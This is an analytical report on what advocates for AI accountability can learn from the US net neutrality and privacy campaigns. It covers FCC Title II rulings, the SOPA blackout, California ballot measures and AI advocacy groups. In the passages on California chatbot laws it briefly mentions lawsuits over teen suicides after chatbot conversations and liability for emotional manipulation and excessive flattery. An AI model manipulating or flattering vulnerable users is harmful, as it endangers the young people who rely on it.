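# Lessons for AI accountability coalitions from the net neutrality and online privacy campaigns

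## What the campaigns wanted and what became of them

Since the early 2000s, advocacy groups in the United States and Europe have campaigned for net neutrality and online privacy. Net neutrality advocates wanted internet providers to carry all lawful traffic without blocking, slowing or favouring any of it. Privacy advocates wanted limits on what online services may do with personal data. Both campaigns won rules, but regulators and courts later undid several of them. Legislatures are now debating who should be responsible for harm from artificial intelligence (AI), and advocates and lawyers have begun to use this history as a guide, though they disagree about its lessons.

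### What an internet access provider can do to traffic

An internet access provider is the cable or telephone company that connects a home or a phone to the rest of the network. The Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), a federal appeals ruling on net neutrality, describes providers such as Spectrum, Xfinity and AT&T as linking "end users", the subscribers, to "edge providers" such as Netflix, Amazon, Facebook and Google. When a subscriber plays a Netflix film, the request travels over the provider's line and across other networks to Netflix's servers, and the film comes back over the same line. The subscriber cannot avoid that line, so the provider can treat some data differently from the rest.

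In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, banned three practices by broadband providers. *Net Neutrality Law* (Linebaugh, 2022), a legal overview for Congress, defines them. Blocking stops a lawful site, app or service from reaching the subscriber. Throttling slows or degrades traffic because of its content or the app or service it belongs to. Paid prioritization moves some traffic ahead of the rest in exchange for payment, so a film service that could not pay might reach its viewers more slowly than a rival that could.

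Campaigners could point to specific cases. Comcast interfered with its subscribers' use of file-sharing programs, and two advocacy groups complained to the FCC. Another case came from Verizon's lawsuit over the FCC's 2010 rules. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC in 2015, recalls in Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* (2024) that Verizon's lawyer told the judges the company would be exploring discriminatory arrangements if not for those rules.

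One popular example fits the definitions less well. In 2018, Verizon severely slowed the mobile connection of Santa Clara County firefighters during a wildfire and told them to buy a more expensive plan (van Schewick, 2026, *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*). Because Verizon slowed the whole connection rather than a particular app, a ban on slowing particular content would not clearly have covered the case. California addressed it in a separate law on emergency services.

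Most of the argument in court has been about classification. Title II of the Communications Act applies to common carriers, companies that must serve everyone on fair terms. Wheeler traces the idea to medieval England, where the common law came to forbid a ferry operator from turning away a man's crop to please the local lord. American law later put the same duty on telegraph and telephone companies. Under Title II, a carrier must connect customers on reasonable request, charge just and reasonable rates, and avoid unjust discrimination. Customers can complain to the FCC about a breach or sue for damages. The FCC may waive duties it finds unnecessary, and in its 2024 rules it waived most of them, including rate regulation.

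Title II applies only to a "telecommunications service", which moves data without changing it, and not to an "information service", which stores, processes or retrieves data. Internet access has features of both, and the FCC has changed its classification with successive administrations. In 2014 a federal court ruled that the FCC could not impose carrier-like duties, such as a ban on blocking, on companies it had placed outside Title II. Federal net neutrality rules have depended on Title II ever since.

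### How notice and consent became the American standard for personal data

Search engines, social networks and many apps are free to use. *People Power and Advancing Rights, Justice, and Democracy in the AI Age*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers that takes the campaigners' side, describes how they make money: they draw people in with a free service, record what they do there, and use that record to sell targeted advertising. Some companies also sell the data to brokers, who combine it with other sources into files on almost every American adult and sell lists of people under labels such as "getting divorced".

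The companies do not always know where the data goes. In 2024, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, published a study of large social media and video services. Bedoya (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, highlighted the findings he thought most important. Some services had inferred users' income and whether they were divorced. No company gave the staff a full list of the outsiders with whom it shared personal data, and some claimed that making one was impossible. All of the companies also operated in Europe, but only a few gave Americans every protection that European law gave Europeans.

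American law mostly permits this so long as the company discloses it. Under "notice and consent", a company describes its data practices in a policy and the user agrees, usually by clicking a button. The idea began as part of a broader set of protections. In 1973 a federal department published a set of fair information practices, and by the late 1990s the FTC had reduced these and later codes to four principles, which it restated in *Privacy Online* (2000). Notice means telling people what a company collects and why, and choice means giving them a say over further uses. Access lets them see and correct their data, and security obliges the company to protect it. The FTC added that the principles would not work without some means of enforcement.

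There are two competing explanations for why the list shrank. The AFT article attributes it to a political defeat in the 1970s, when civil rights and labour advocates wanted firm limits on collection, business interests preferred procedures, and policymakers sided with business. FTC officials gave a reason based on markets. They called industry self-regulation the preferred approach, and Commissioner Thomas Leary, commenting on *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), complained that his colleagues had never explained why well-informed consumers could not discipline companies themselves. If consumers can do this, the law needs to secure little more than notice.

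The FTC's own surveys give that view only weak support. In 1998, 92 per cent of a random sample of commercial websites collected personal information, but only 14 per cent disclosed anything about what they did with it. Two years later 88 per cent posted some disclosure. Of the sites that collected identifying data, however, only 20 per cent put all four principles into practice even in part, and 41 per cent met the basic standards for notice and choice. The commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* objected that self-regulation was still making progress. Congress did not pass a law, and notice and consent stayed in place by default. The AFT article puts much of the blame for Congress's inaction on the attacks of September 2001, after which lawmakers wanted more surveillance.

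### What accountability means, and for whom

Both campaigns wanted companies to behave well, and also wanted someone outside the company to be able to demand an explanation and penalise it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines a party as accountable to a forum, such as a regulator, a court or the public, if the forum can ask for information about the party's actions, discuss the answers with it, and sanction it. Kun holds that there is no accountability without the possibility of a sanction. By this definition, a privacy policy falls well short, since it supplies some information but gives the reader no way to question or punish the company.

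In AI the duty can fall on both the developer that builds a model and the deployer that uses it. Suppose a bank buys a model to decide who gets a loan, and the model rejects good applicants from one neighbourhood. To hold the developer accountable, a forum would ask what data it trained the model on, what tests it ran and which faults it knew about. The bank would have to explain why it relied on the model and whether anyone checked the refusals. Each company can blame the other, and the applicant usually sees neither the tests nor the checks. Much of the current argument over AI law is about how to divide the duty between developers and deployers.

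### The organisations, and a change of opponent

A small number of groups appear again and again in the older fights.

- Free Press is a media reform group that campaigns for net neutrality with petitions, research and lawsuits.
- Public Knowledge is a Washington group that specialises in telecommunications and copyright policy. It joined Free Press in the complaint against Comcast.
- The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a San Francisco organisation of lawyers, technologists and activists, and works on both issues.
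- Fight for the Future organises mass online protests.
- The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) litigates, lobbies and testifies on privacy.
- The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is much older and broader, and was warning about corporate data collection by the early 1970s.
- noyb, short for "none of your business", is the Vienna group that Max Schrems founded to bring complaints under European privacy law.

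The groups that work mainly on AI are newer, and they worry about different things.

- The AI Now Institute studies the power of AI companies and argues for binding limits on them.
- The Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, documents bias in systems such as facial recognition.
- Encode began as a student organisation and backs state AI bills.
- The Center for AI Safety concentrates on catastrophic risks.
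- The Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies Congress for AI rules.

These groups cannot simply copy the older campaigns, because those campaigns faced different opponents. The opponents of net neutrality were the access providers. As late as 2024, the cable association and the US Chamber of Commerce were paying for television commercials against the rules. Platforms, the companies that run services over internet connections, had reason to side with the campaigners because providers could slow their traffic or charge for it. Some promoted the cause to their users. In January 2015, the blogging site Tumblr put up links to Fight for the Future and a countdown to the FCC's vote, according to the Wikipedia article *Net neutrality in the United States*.

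In the privacy campaigns, the platforms were the opponents. Limits on data collection restrict how Google and Meta earn money, and the platforms have spent heavily on lobbying. Meta alone had one lobbyist for every six members of Congress in the first nine months of 2025, according to the AFT article. The two fights overlap at one point, because access providers also hold personal data. EPIC, a privacy group, explained in *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025) that it had supported net neutrality rules partly because they would probably have ended the sale of location data without consent.

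AI looks more like privacy in this respect. Wheeler observes in the Brookings piece that the major AI providers are often the dominant platforms, which have more economic weight than the access providers. A coalition that seeks accountability from AI developers will therefore be opposed by some of the net neutrality campaign's former allies.

### Outcomes, 2002 to 2026

Linebaugh follows the federal net neutrality fight order by order to 2022, and the Sixth Circuit's opinion continues the account to 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The Net Neutrality Debate* (2020) covers a failed attempt in Congress, and Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026) covers the privacy bills. In the table, "win" and "loss" are from the campaigners' point of view, and a "reversal" is a later decision that undid a win.

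| Date | Field | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Net neutrality | FCC places cable internet outside Title II; the Supreme Court agrees in 2005 | Loss |
| 2008–2010 | Net neutrality | FCC orders Comcast to stop interfering with file-sharing; a court throws the order out | Win, then reversal |
| 2010–2014 | Net neutrality | FCC adopts binding rules without Title II; a court strikes down the main ones | Win, then reversal |
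| 2015–2017 | Net neutrality | FCC adopts stronger rules under Title II; a new majority repeals them | Win, then reversal |
| 2018 | Privacy | The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation takes effect; California passes the first broad state law | Win |
| 2018 | Net neutrality | California passes its own law, which survives a challenge in federal court | Win |
| 2019 | Net neutrality | House votes 232–190 to restore the 2015 rules; the Senate never takes up the bill | Loss |
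| 2022 | Privacy | American Data Privacy and Protection Act dies without a floor vote | Loss |
| 2024 | Privacy | American Privacy Rights Act fails | Loss |
| 2024 | AI | California's governor vetoes a safety bill for the largest models | Loss |
| 2024–2025 | Net neutrality | FCC restores the rules under Title II; the Sixth Circuit strikes them down | Win, then reversal |
| 2025 | AI | Senate votes 99–1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | Win |
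| 2025 | AI | California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Win |
| 2026 | Privacy | Four more states pass broad privacy laws | Win |
| June 2026 | AI | Bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years | Undecided |
| November 2026 | Net neutrality | California takes federal money on terms that forbid it to enforce its law, and says it will keep the law | Win, now under threat |

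The 2022 and 2024 privacy bills would have created national rights, but they would also have overridden many state laws, and lawmakers from California and elsewhere opposed them for that reason. Not every campaigner regretted their failure. The number of state privacy laws rose from 20 at the start of 2026 to 24 by June, according to American Legal Blogger's *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States* (2026). These laws vary a good deal in strength, and EPIC and EFF told Tech Brew that industry groups had helped write many of them (*Will US AI regulation follow the same path as data privacy?*).

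Once California could enforce its net neutrality law, AT&T and Verizon stopped exempting their own video apps from customers' data caps, as van Schewick notes. The threat to the law comes from a $1.4 billion broadband grant. Johnson (2026) reports in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* that the state accepted the grant while challenging its conditions. The courts offer no immediate way to restore the federal rules, because the groups that had defended them announced in Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025) that they would not appeal. Some safety advocates already criticize the House AI draft, and one of their groups told Roll Call for *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

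### Five explanations

People who fought or studied these campaigns explain the record in five ways. Some credit public pressure, and think campaigners won when enough people made a simple demand too loudly for officials to ignore. Others think business allies and well-placed insiders mattered more than the crowds, and decided the outcome when their interests happened to match the campaigners'. A more pessimistic group argues that companies shape the laws meant to restrain them and then decide for themselves what compliance requires, so winning a new law may change little. Litigators and enforcement officials tend to answer that accountability comes from regulators and injured people who can take a company to court and make it pay. Finally, opponents of the rules think the campaigns overstated the harm. Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner in the minority, wrote in the *Dissenting Statement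 of Commissioner Brendan Carr* (2024) that the American internet had "thrived in the absence of 1930s command and control regulation".

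## The view that public pressure wins

Technology policy usually favours lobbyists, because a few companies follow each bill closely and almost nobody else has heard of it. People who credit public pressure think campaigners won when enough voters learned about a proposal in a short time, objected to it for the same reason and told their representatives so. Politicians who had seen no risk in siding with an industry suddenly saw one. Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts, researchers at Harvard's Berkman Center, gathered most of the evidence for this view in two studies of online campaigns.

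In Techdirt's *How The SOPA Blackout Happened*, Tiffiniy Cheng, who co-founded Fight for the Future, says her group planned to make it very clear that the bill was unjust, then let thousands of people contact Congress with one click. She says the internet let a few people gather scattered objectors into a large opposition within weeks, though such upsets normally take years of organising.

### The defeat of SOPA and PIPA

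Since 1998, American law had required web hosts to take down individual infringing files when a copyright owner notified them, but not to block whole sites. In September 2010, Senators Patrick Leahy and Orrin Hatch introduced a bill that would have let the Justice Department quickly shut down sites that carried pirated films and music. It failed to pass that year, and Leahy reintroduced it in May 2011 as the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA). The House version, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), followed that October. Hollywood, the record companies, the US Chamber of Commerce and senior members of both parties backed the effort.

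*Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) traced the fight through 9,757 online stories from September 2010 to January 2012. The researchers' software started from stories that named the bills and followed links to further stories until it found no new ones. The researchers then counted the links each site received from the others, read many of the stories and talked to some of the participants. A link count gives a fair idea of who influenced the people writing about the bills, but it is a poor guide to how many people read each site. The study also left out Facebook, Twitter and email.

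The argument stayed small for the first year. In the first two weeks, the Hill was the only traditional outlet to report on the bill, while technology sites such as CNET, Wired and Techdirt warned about it. EFF published a letter from 87 internet engineers, who warned that the bill could break up the system that matches web addresses to computers. Demand Progress, a left-leaning group, gathered more than 300,000 petition signatures. When a Senate committee approved the bill in November 2010, conservative and libertarian bloggers joined the opposition, and Patrick Ruffini, who ran online campaigns for the right, worked alongside Demand Progress. Senator Ron Wyden, not this opposition, stopped the bill by placing a hold on it, a procedure that lets a single senator delay a vote. He did the same to PIPA the following May.

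The campaign grew after SOPA reached the House on 26 October 2011, although the researchers found only 61 stories in the following week. Cheng and her co-founder Holmes Wilson decided that websites should protest by shutting down, as SOPA might force them to. They built a tool that covered a site with a notice about the bill and a form for writing to Congress. Tumblr and tens of thousands of other sites took part on 16 November, which the organisers called American Censorship Day. Cheng counts millions of emails and close to 100,000 calls.

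Business support then began to weaken. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, came out against SOPA on 21 November. A month later the House Judiciary Committee published a long list of corporate supporters, hoping to show that the bill was good for business. On 22 December a user of the discussion site Reddit proposed a boycott of Go Daddy, a seller of web addresses that supported the bill, and the company changed sides the next day.

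Supporters also lost a favourite statistic in early January 2012, when Julian Sanchez of the libertarian Cato Institute debunked the claim that piracy cost the American economy $58 billion a year. Few sites linked to his article directly, but Techdirt and EFF did, and Reddit sent readers to Techdirt. Benkler and colleagues call this an "attention backbone", in which well-known sites pass along the work of obscure ones, so an expert with a small audience can reach a large one.

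On 14 January the White House, answering petitions with more than 50,000 signatures, said it did not support the bills. Four days later Wikipedia blacked out its pages for a day, after a debate among more than 2,000 of its contributors. Reddit did the same, and more than 115,000 sites went dark or changed their home pages, according to *Jan 18, 2012* (Sifry 2022). Sifry puts the number of people who told Congress or the petition sites that they objected at ten to fifteen million. Cheng puts the total number of participants at 24 million.

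Those totals come from people who welcomed the result. The news organisation ProPublica kept a firmer count, based on what members of Congress had said in public. On 18 January, 80 members supported the bills and 31 opposed them. The next day, 65 supported them and 101 opposed them. Supporters fell by only 15 while opponents rose by 70, so most of the new opponents had probably taken no public position before. The blackout seems to have worked more by making it risky for other members to stay quiet than by converting the bills' supporters. Congress shelved both bills within two days.

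### Did Google direct the protest?

Michael O'Leary of the Motion Picture Association of America instead said the outcry "was driven mostly by Google", which he accused of using its control of online platforms to spread misinformation. Harris (2012), in *PIPA / SOPA and the Online Tsunami*, called this flatly wrong, arguing that nobody could have directed a protest with so many independent participants. Harris spoke for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group that had published its first warning about the legislation in September 2010.

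The Harvard chronology supports Harris's account of how the protest began. Small technology sites and non-profits made the arguments for more than a year before the large companies became prominent in November 2011. Over the 17 months, Google's pages received 64 links, compared with 337 for Techdirt and 315 for EFF.

However, link counts are a poor measure of Google's influence at the end. On 18 January the company linked to its own petition from its home page, and Sifry reports that 4.5 million people signed, compared with a million for EFF's. Google also gave money to many of the advocacy groups in those years. The researchers could not observe organisers' planning meetings, phone calls and emails, or companies' private lobbying. On this evidence Google did not direct the protest, but nobody can say whether the bills would have failed without the company. Benkler and colleagues reject the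 idea that this was ordinary lobbying with new players, but they accept that technology companies won by going along with a movement whose aims matched their own.

They also list reasons the case might not repeat. Opponents only had to block a bill, and Congress offers many places to do that. The subject mattered most to the people who were best at using the internet, and copyright did not divide the parties.

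### The 2014 net neutrality campaign

Net neutrality was a harder test because campaigners wanted a regulator to act and the issue divided the parties. After a court struck down the FCC's main rules in January 2014, Chairman Tom Wheeler prepared a cautious replacement. His proposal of 15 May left access providers outside Title II and appeared to let them sell priority on "commercially reasonable" terms, though he disputed that reading. Nine months later the FCC adopted strong rules under Title II.

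Much of the public response came through the FCC's comment process. On 1 June the comedian John Oliver covered the subject on his television show and urged viewers to write in. By July the FCC had received about 800,000 comments. The Sunlight Foundation, an open-government group, analysed them and linked nearly half to five organised campaigns, including those of EFF and the site Battle for the Net.

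On 10 September, days before the second comment deadline, activists staged the Internet Slowdown. By their count, more than 40,000 websites displayed a spinning loading icon and asked visitors to contact lawmakers. Battle for the Net counted more than 2 million emails, more than 300,000 phone calls and nearly 800,000 further comments to the FCC.

The Sunlight Foundation's second analysis complicates this story. In the second round, 60 per cent of comments opposed the rules. Form letters from one group, American Commitment, made up 56.5 per cent of all comments, or about 94 per cent of the opposing ones. Only about 1 per cent of the comments that were not form letters opposed the rules, much as in the first round.

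The opponents did not gain from this, as they should have if volume alone decided such matters. Reporters focused on the supporters and the total number of comments, and Wheeler later cited more than 4 million comments as a reason to act, without mentioning how many came from opponents. Faris, Roberts and colleagues (2016) conclude in *The Role of the Networked Public Sphere* that American Commitment's effort backfired because the group never won the public argument over what the comments meant. That seems right, but it also means that officials and reporters mattered more than the simplest version of the theory allows, because they decided which comments represented the public.

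To find out who was winning that argument, Faris and colleagues collected more than 15,600 stories from January to November 2014 and mapped the more than 11,000 links between them. They added data on Twitter posts, Google searches and clicks through the link-shortening service Bitly. They then took the top 30 stories on each of three measures (links received, Twitter shares and Bitly clicks) and 200 linked stories at random. They sorted these by hand into stories that only supported net neutrality, stories that only opposed it and stories that did neither.

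The 30 most-linked stories received 1,825 links, of which 961 went to supportive stories, 742 to neutral ones and 122 to opposing ones. That is about eight supportive links for each opposing one. The ratio in the random sample was about 7 to 1. These ratios overstate the opponents' support, because many writers linked to their statements to criticise them. Senator Ted Cruz's tweet calling net neutrality "Obamacare for the Internet" drew 58 links, and only four clearly came from people who agreed with him. None of the most-shared stories on Twitter opposed the rules. The coders disagreed fairly often about whether a story was supportive or neutral, but much less about which stories were opposed, so the finding that support outweighed opposition looks reliable.

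It is harder to show that winning the debate led to winning the policy. Faris and colleagues argue for the link by comparison with 2010, when an earlier chairman, Julius Genachowski, floated a version of Title II and members of both parties in Congress beat it back. Wheeler's May proposal suggests that he had learned from that defeat. The researchers say the only significant new factor between May and November was mass mobilisation online, and they think it was decisive.

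Their own account includes another new factor, the Republican victory in the midterm elections on 4 November 2014. President Obama asked the FCC for Title II rules six days later. The researchers report that he had given up on working with congressional Republicans and was looking for things he could do without them, but they concede that outsiders cannot tell how much this influenced him. Press accounts at the time also gave much of the credit to start-up executives and White House staff, and that explanation has its own defenders. The study does establish that Obama could expect millions of people to welcome the decision, which had not been clear in 2010.

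Its method also misses much of what happens in private channels. American Commitment apparently recruited by email, and it left almost no trace in the links even though it produced more than half of the comments in one round. Faris and colleagues take this as a reason for caution, since other private channels, most obviously lobbying, may have mattered too.

### Why the SOPA crowd never became an organisation

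A lasting organisation of the people who stopped SOPA would have been powerful, but nobody built one. Sifry, who writes about politics and technology, compares the blackout of 18 January 2012 with two later scandals. In June 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the National Security Agency was secretly collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling company, had harvested the data of more than 50 million Facebook users. People were angry both times, but neither scandal led to another protest like the blackout. The 22 million comments filed on net neutrality in 2017 are not the exception they seem to be, because nearly 80 per cent were fake.

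Sifry asked several participants why. Wilson, of Fight for the Future, gave mostly practical reasons. The group had set up an "Internet Defense League", but each new threat needed a fresh explanation and a different coalition, and meeting in person takes a lot of time. Wilson said privacy had always been harder to organise around because people felt there was so little anyone could do. Cheng recalled a half-hearted attempt at local internet rights clubs.

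Ethan Zuckerman, who ran a media research centre at MIT for most of the period, thought it was easier to campaign about a law than about companies that people use every day. People also like free services, and a serious fight against data collection would mean paying for them. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and long-time organiser with EFF, stressed that the companies had changed. In 2012 many internet firms competed for users who could easily leave, so they had reason to take the users' side. A few very large firms have since replaced them and lobby as effectively as Hollywood does, so advocates for users now often have to fight both these firms and Hollywood.

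These recollections all come from people on one side, who differ about which cause matters most. Doctorow's account has the clearest implication for AI campaigns. In 2012, Google and Tumblr showed the message to millions of people who were not looking for it. A campaign to hold Google accountable for its AI models will have to reach those people some other way.

### Ballot measures as a threat

In California, a campaign can apply pressure without keeping the public mobilized. Anyone who gathers enough signatures can put a proposed law to the voters, and the legislature cannot easily amend a law that voters have passed. Companies and legislators therefore have a reason to bargain before the vote.

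California's 2018 privacy act began as a ballot initiative. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, spent about $3 million of his own money on the initiative, which would have given Californians new rights over their data, and his campaign submitted more than 600,000 signatures. Technology and telecommunications companies had funded opposition to it. Mactaggart offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June 2018, the last day he could do so. Legislators wrote the bill in about a week and passed it unanimously, and the governor signed it on the deadline. The companies had reason to prefer a statute to the initiative, because they could hope to get it amended later.

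The bargain gave up the broad private right of action in Mactaggart's initiative, and the act lets people sue only over certain data breaches. The campaign is also an odd example of public pressure, because one rich man paid for it and there were no mass protests at the legislature. Legislators acted because they believed voters would approve the initiative.

Seven years later, campaigners tried something similar with AI chatbots. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required companion chatbots to meet safety requirements before companies offered them to minors. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. The group then filed a ballot initiative, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, responded with its own. According to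 CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's text largely repeated existing law, and each measure provided that whichever won more votes would prevail.

In January 2026 the two sponsors merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required independent safety audits and banned the sale of children's data without parental consent. It would also have banned targeted advertising and required companies to establish users' ages, Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported. The sponsors needed 546,651 valid signatures by 25 June to qualify the measure for the November ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Minors Initiative (2026)*.

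Other advocates were dismayed. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett, whose group CITED had sponsored state AI laws, complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI, leaving out the groups it had worked with. He also thought the measure defined harm too narrowly, covering only "severe harms" and not emotional distress. Any later change would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, so voters might lock in weak rules while the technology moved on. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, defended the deal as strategic and said he would use any political tool that got most of what he wanted for children.

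In March more than two dozen organisations, including Encode and EPIC, signed a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the initiative. EPIC (2026) said the initiative would limit families' ability to sue and let a company write its own rules. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations of young people.

Later that month, Common Sense Media endorsed a new bill in the legislature. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 as "Adam's Law", after Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires chatbot companies to alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm.

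Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, adds that companies can be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of output, including emotional manipulation and excessive flattery. This partly addresses Bennett's complaint about emotional harm. OpenAI supported the law, though a year earlier it had argued against state regulation of AI. It also helped negotiate the text, as did Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic. Anthropic secured an exemption on the grounds that it does not allow users under 18.

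The comparison with 2018 holds only in part. Both times a threatened vote preceded a law that the legislature could amend more freely than a ballot measure. But the 2018 threat came from outside the industry, while in 2026 an AI company co-sponsored the measure, and the measure's critics saw the vote itself as the danger. Raine's death and the lawsuits also gave legislators strong reasons to act apart from the ballot.

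### A mass movement on AI

Americans have become uneasy about AI. In the Associated Press-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and 8 per cent said development was too slow. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). One of them, a Quinnipiac poll from September, found 73 per cent at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

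The SOPA fight suggests that campaigns don't need majorities in polls to win, and that such majorities aren't enough on their own. In October 2011 hardly anyone was writing about the bill, let alone answering polls on it. The campaign won because people who cared acted together against one bill on one day. Poll respondents who worry about AI may not know of any bill, or may want quite different things from one another.

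Advocates disagree about whether to turn this unease into a movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that people worried about catastrophic risks have mostly worked from the inside, as researchers at AI companies or advisers to governments. They helped bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded, and parts of the European Union's AI Act, which the EU has moved to weaken and delay. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, argues that a social movement could supply the pressure that insiders lack. Cathy Rogers, a co-author of its report, draws on the climate movement, where groups with very different tactics agree on one goal. She is unsure whether people worried about copyright, jobs, privacy or human extinction could agree on one.

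Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks advocates should not try to build a mass movement. He expects crude slogans to take it over and lead it to demand unworkable policies, and he fears that serious organisations would suffer by association with protesters who look like cranks. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, says that safety researchers and other critics of AI can hardly agree on the facts about, for example, data centres' water use. Rogers replies that many experts underestimate how well the public can follow complex issues. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, wants a broad membership but worries that AI could become as partisan as climate change.

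So far the protests have been small. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has said that people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought an earlier one-day protest had been too easy to ignore. More confrontational protest has risks. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist with links to the group Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Rogers points out that radical groups can also help moderate ones. Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular, but her organisation credits them with making home insulation a prominent issue, and moderate groups then won policy changes.

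Voters had a chance to apply pressure in the November 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds backed by AI investors and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had launched with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI's effects on jobs and children, and on utility bills that they blamed on data centres. There was already some evidence that campaigning on utility bills worked. Abigail Spanberger had won the Virginia governorship in 2025 after promising to make data centres pay their share of electricity costs, as GZERO Media noted.

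Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) argues that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the Democrats' victory in both houses was not a public verdict on AI. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those that favoured safety rules did well, and Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely as a result. Politicians may respond to that record even if AI decided few votes, because it suggests that the industry's money is less dangerous than they had feared.

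Before the election, Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* advised advocates to prepare for the period just after the vote and to get legislation passed before the next primaries made compromise harder. The new Congress begins in January 2027, and any bill it passes will still need President Trump's signature.

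## The view that business allies and insiders decide

People who worked on the 2015 net neutrality rules from the inside give the public less credit for them. They say the FCC chose Title II because start-up executives won over its chairman, and because President Obama, whose party had just lost the Senate, wanted something he could do without Congress. Millions of people had written to the FCC by autumn 2014, but the chairman was still looking for a compromise. A coalition that accepts this account will put less effort into petitions and more into finding companies that want the same rule and officials who will listen to them.

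### The inside story of 2015

Marvin Ammori, a lawyer, linked technology companies and advocacy groups by advising both. In January 2014, after the court struck down the FCC's main rules, he told Tumblr's general counsel that the cause was hopeless, according to Nextgov's *How a Ragtag Band of Activists Won the Battle for Net Neutrality* (2015). Lobbyists at the largest technology companies thought so too. Ammori told Vice that they laughed out loud when he said he had a strategy to win Title II.

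Ammori's first success was a letter protesting the plan Wheeler had announced in April 2014, which avoided Title II. He drafted it with the Stanford law professor Barbara van Schewick, started with a few small start-ups, and eventually collected signatures from about 150 companies, including Google, Facebook, Amazon and Netflix. In the letter, published on 7 May, the companies called the plan a "grave threat to the Internet". Ammori told The Hill (2015) that it "totally shifted the way people in D.C. thought about it". But the big companies objected to discrimination without campaigning for Title II, and Nextgov found that Google and Facebook mostly stayed out of the fight after signing.

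Smaller companies asked for more than larger ones did. Quartz's *Behind the scenes, tech firms tell US internet regulators* reported that Wheeler met the heads of Kickstarter, Tumblr, Vimeo and other companies at Etsy's office in Brooklyn on 15 July. New York firms told him that month that Title II was the "only way" to guarantee net neutrality, and FCC officials later said their unity had surprised him. Wheeler had reason to sympathise, because he had once run a company that delivered data over cable television lines, and it failed when cable operators refused to let it use their networks.

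Two White House aides, R. David Edelman and Tom Power, were meanwhile building their own case. They held dozens of meetings with activists, start-ups and telecommunications companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in AVC's *Startups Matter In DC* (2015). On 17 September a group that included Etsy, Kickstarter and Meetup began a day in Washington at the White House, according to *Startups Head to Washington to Petition for Net Neutrality*, by the start-up lobby group Engine. Politico Magazine (2015) reported that Ammori also encouraged Tumblr's chief executive, David Karp, to raise net neutrality with Obama at a fundraiser.

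Gene Kimmelman, who then ran Public Knowledge, thought none of this was enough until the election. In *Net Neutrality and the Public Interest* (Holt, 2016), he told the media scholar Jennifer Holt that up to September 2014 his group never counted more than 20 senators who supported Title II, despite the millions of emails. The count mattered because Congress funds the FCC and can overturn its rules, and Wheeler kept asking whether he would have the votes.

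The White House was considering Title II, very light regulation, or something in between, and Kimmelman says it nearly always chose the middle option. In late October the White House realised that the Democrats were about to lose the Senate. Some officials had argued for years that Obama should rely more on executive orders and agencies, and now he agreed. He soon acted on immigration, pollution and Cuba. Title II suited the same strategy because it was a clear-cut fight that supporters could easily understand.

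Kimmelman thinks the White House would have let the FCC do something milder if the decision had come up while Obama was trying to hold enough senators to protect his nuclear deal with Iran. At least a few of those senators would have disliked Title II, and he thinks the White House would have avoided a second fight. He worried that campaigners would expect the same methods to win every time.

### How much credit the insiders deserve

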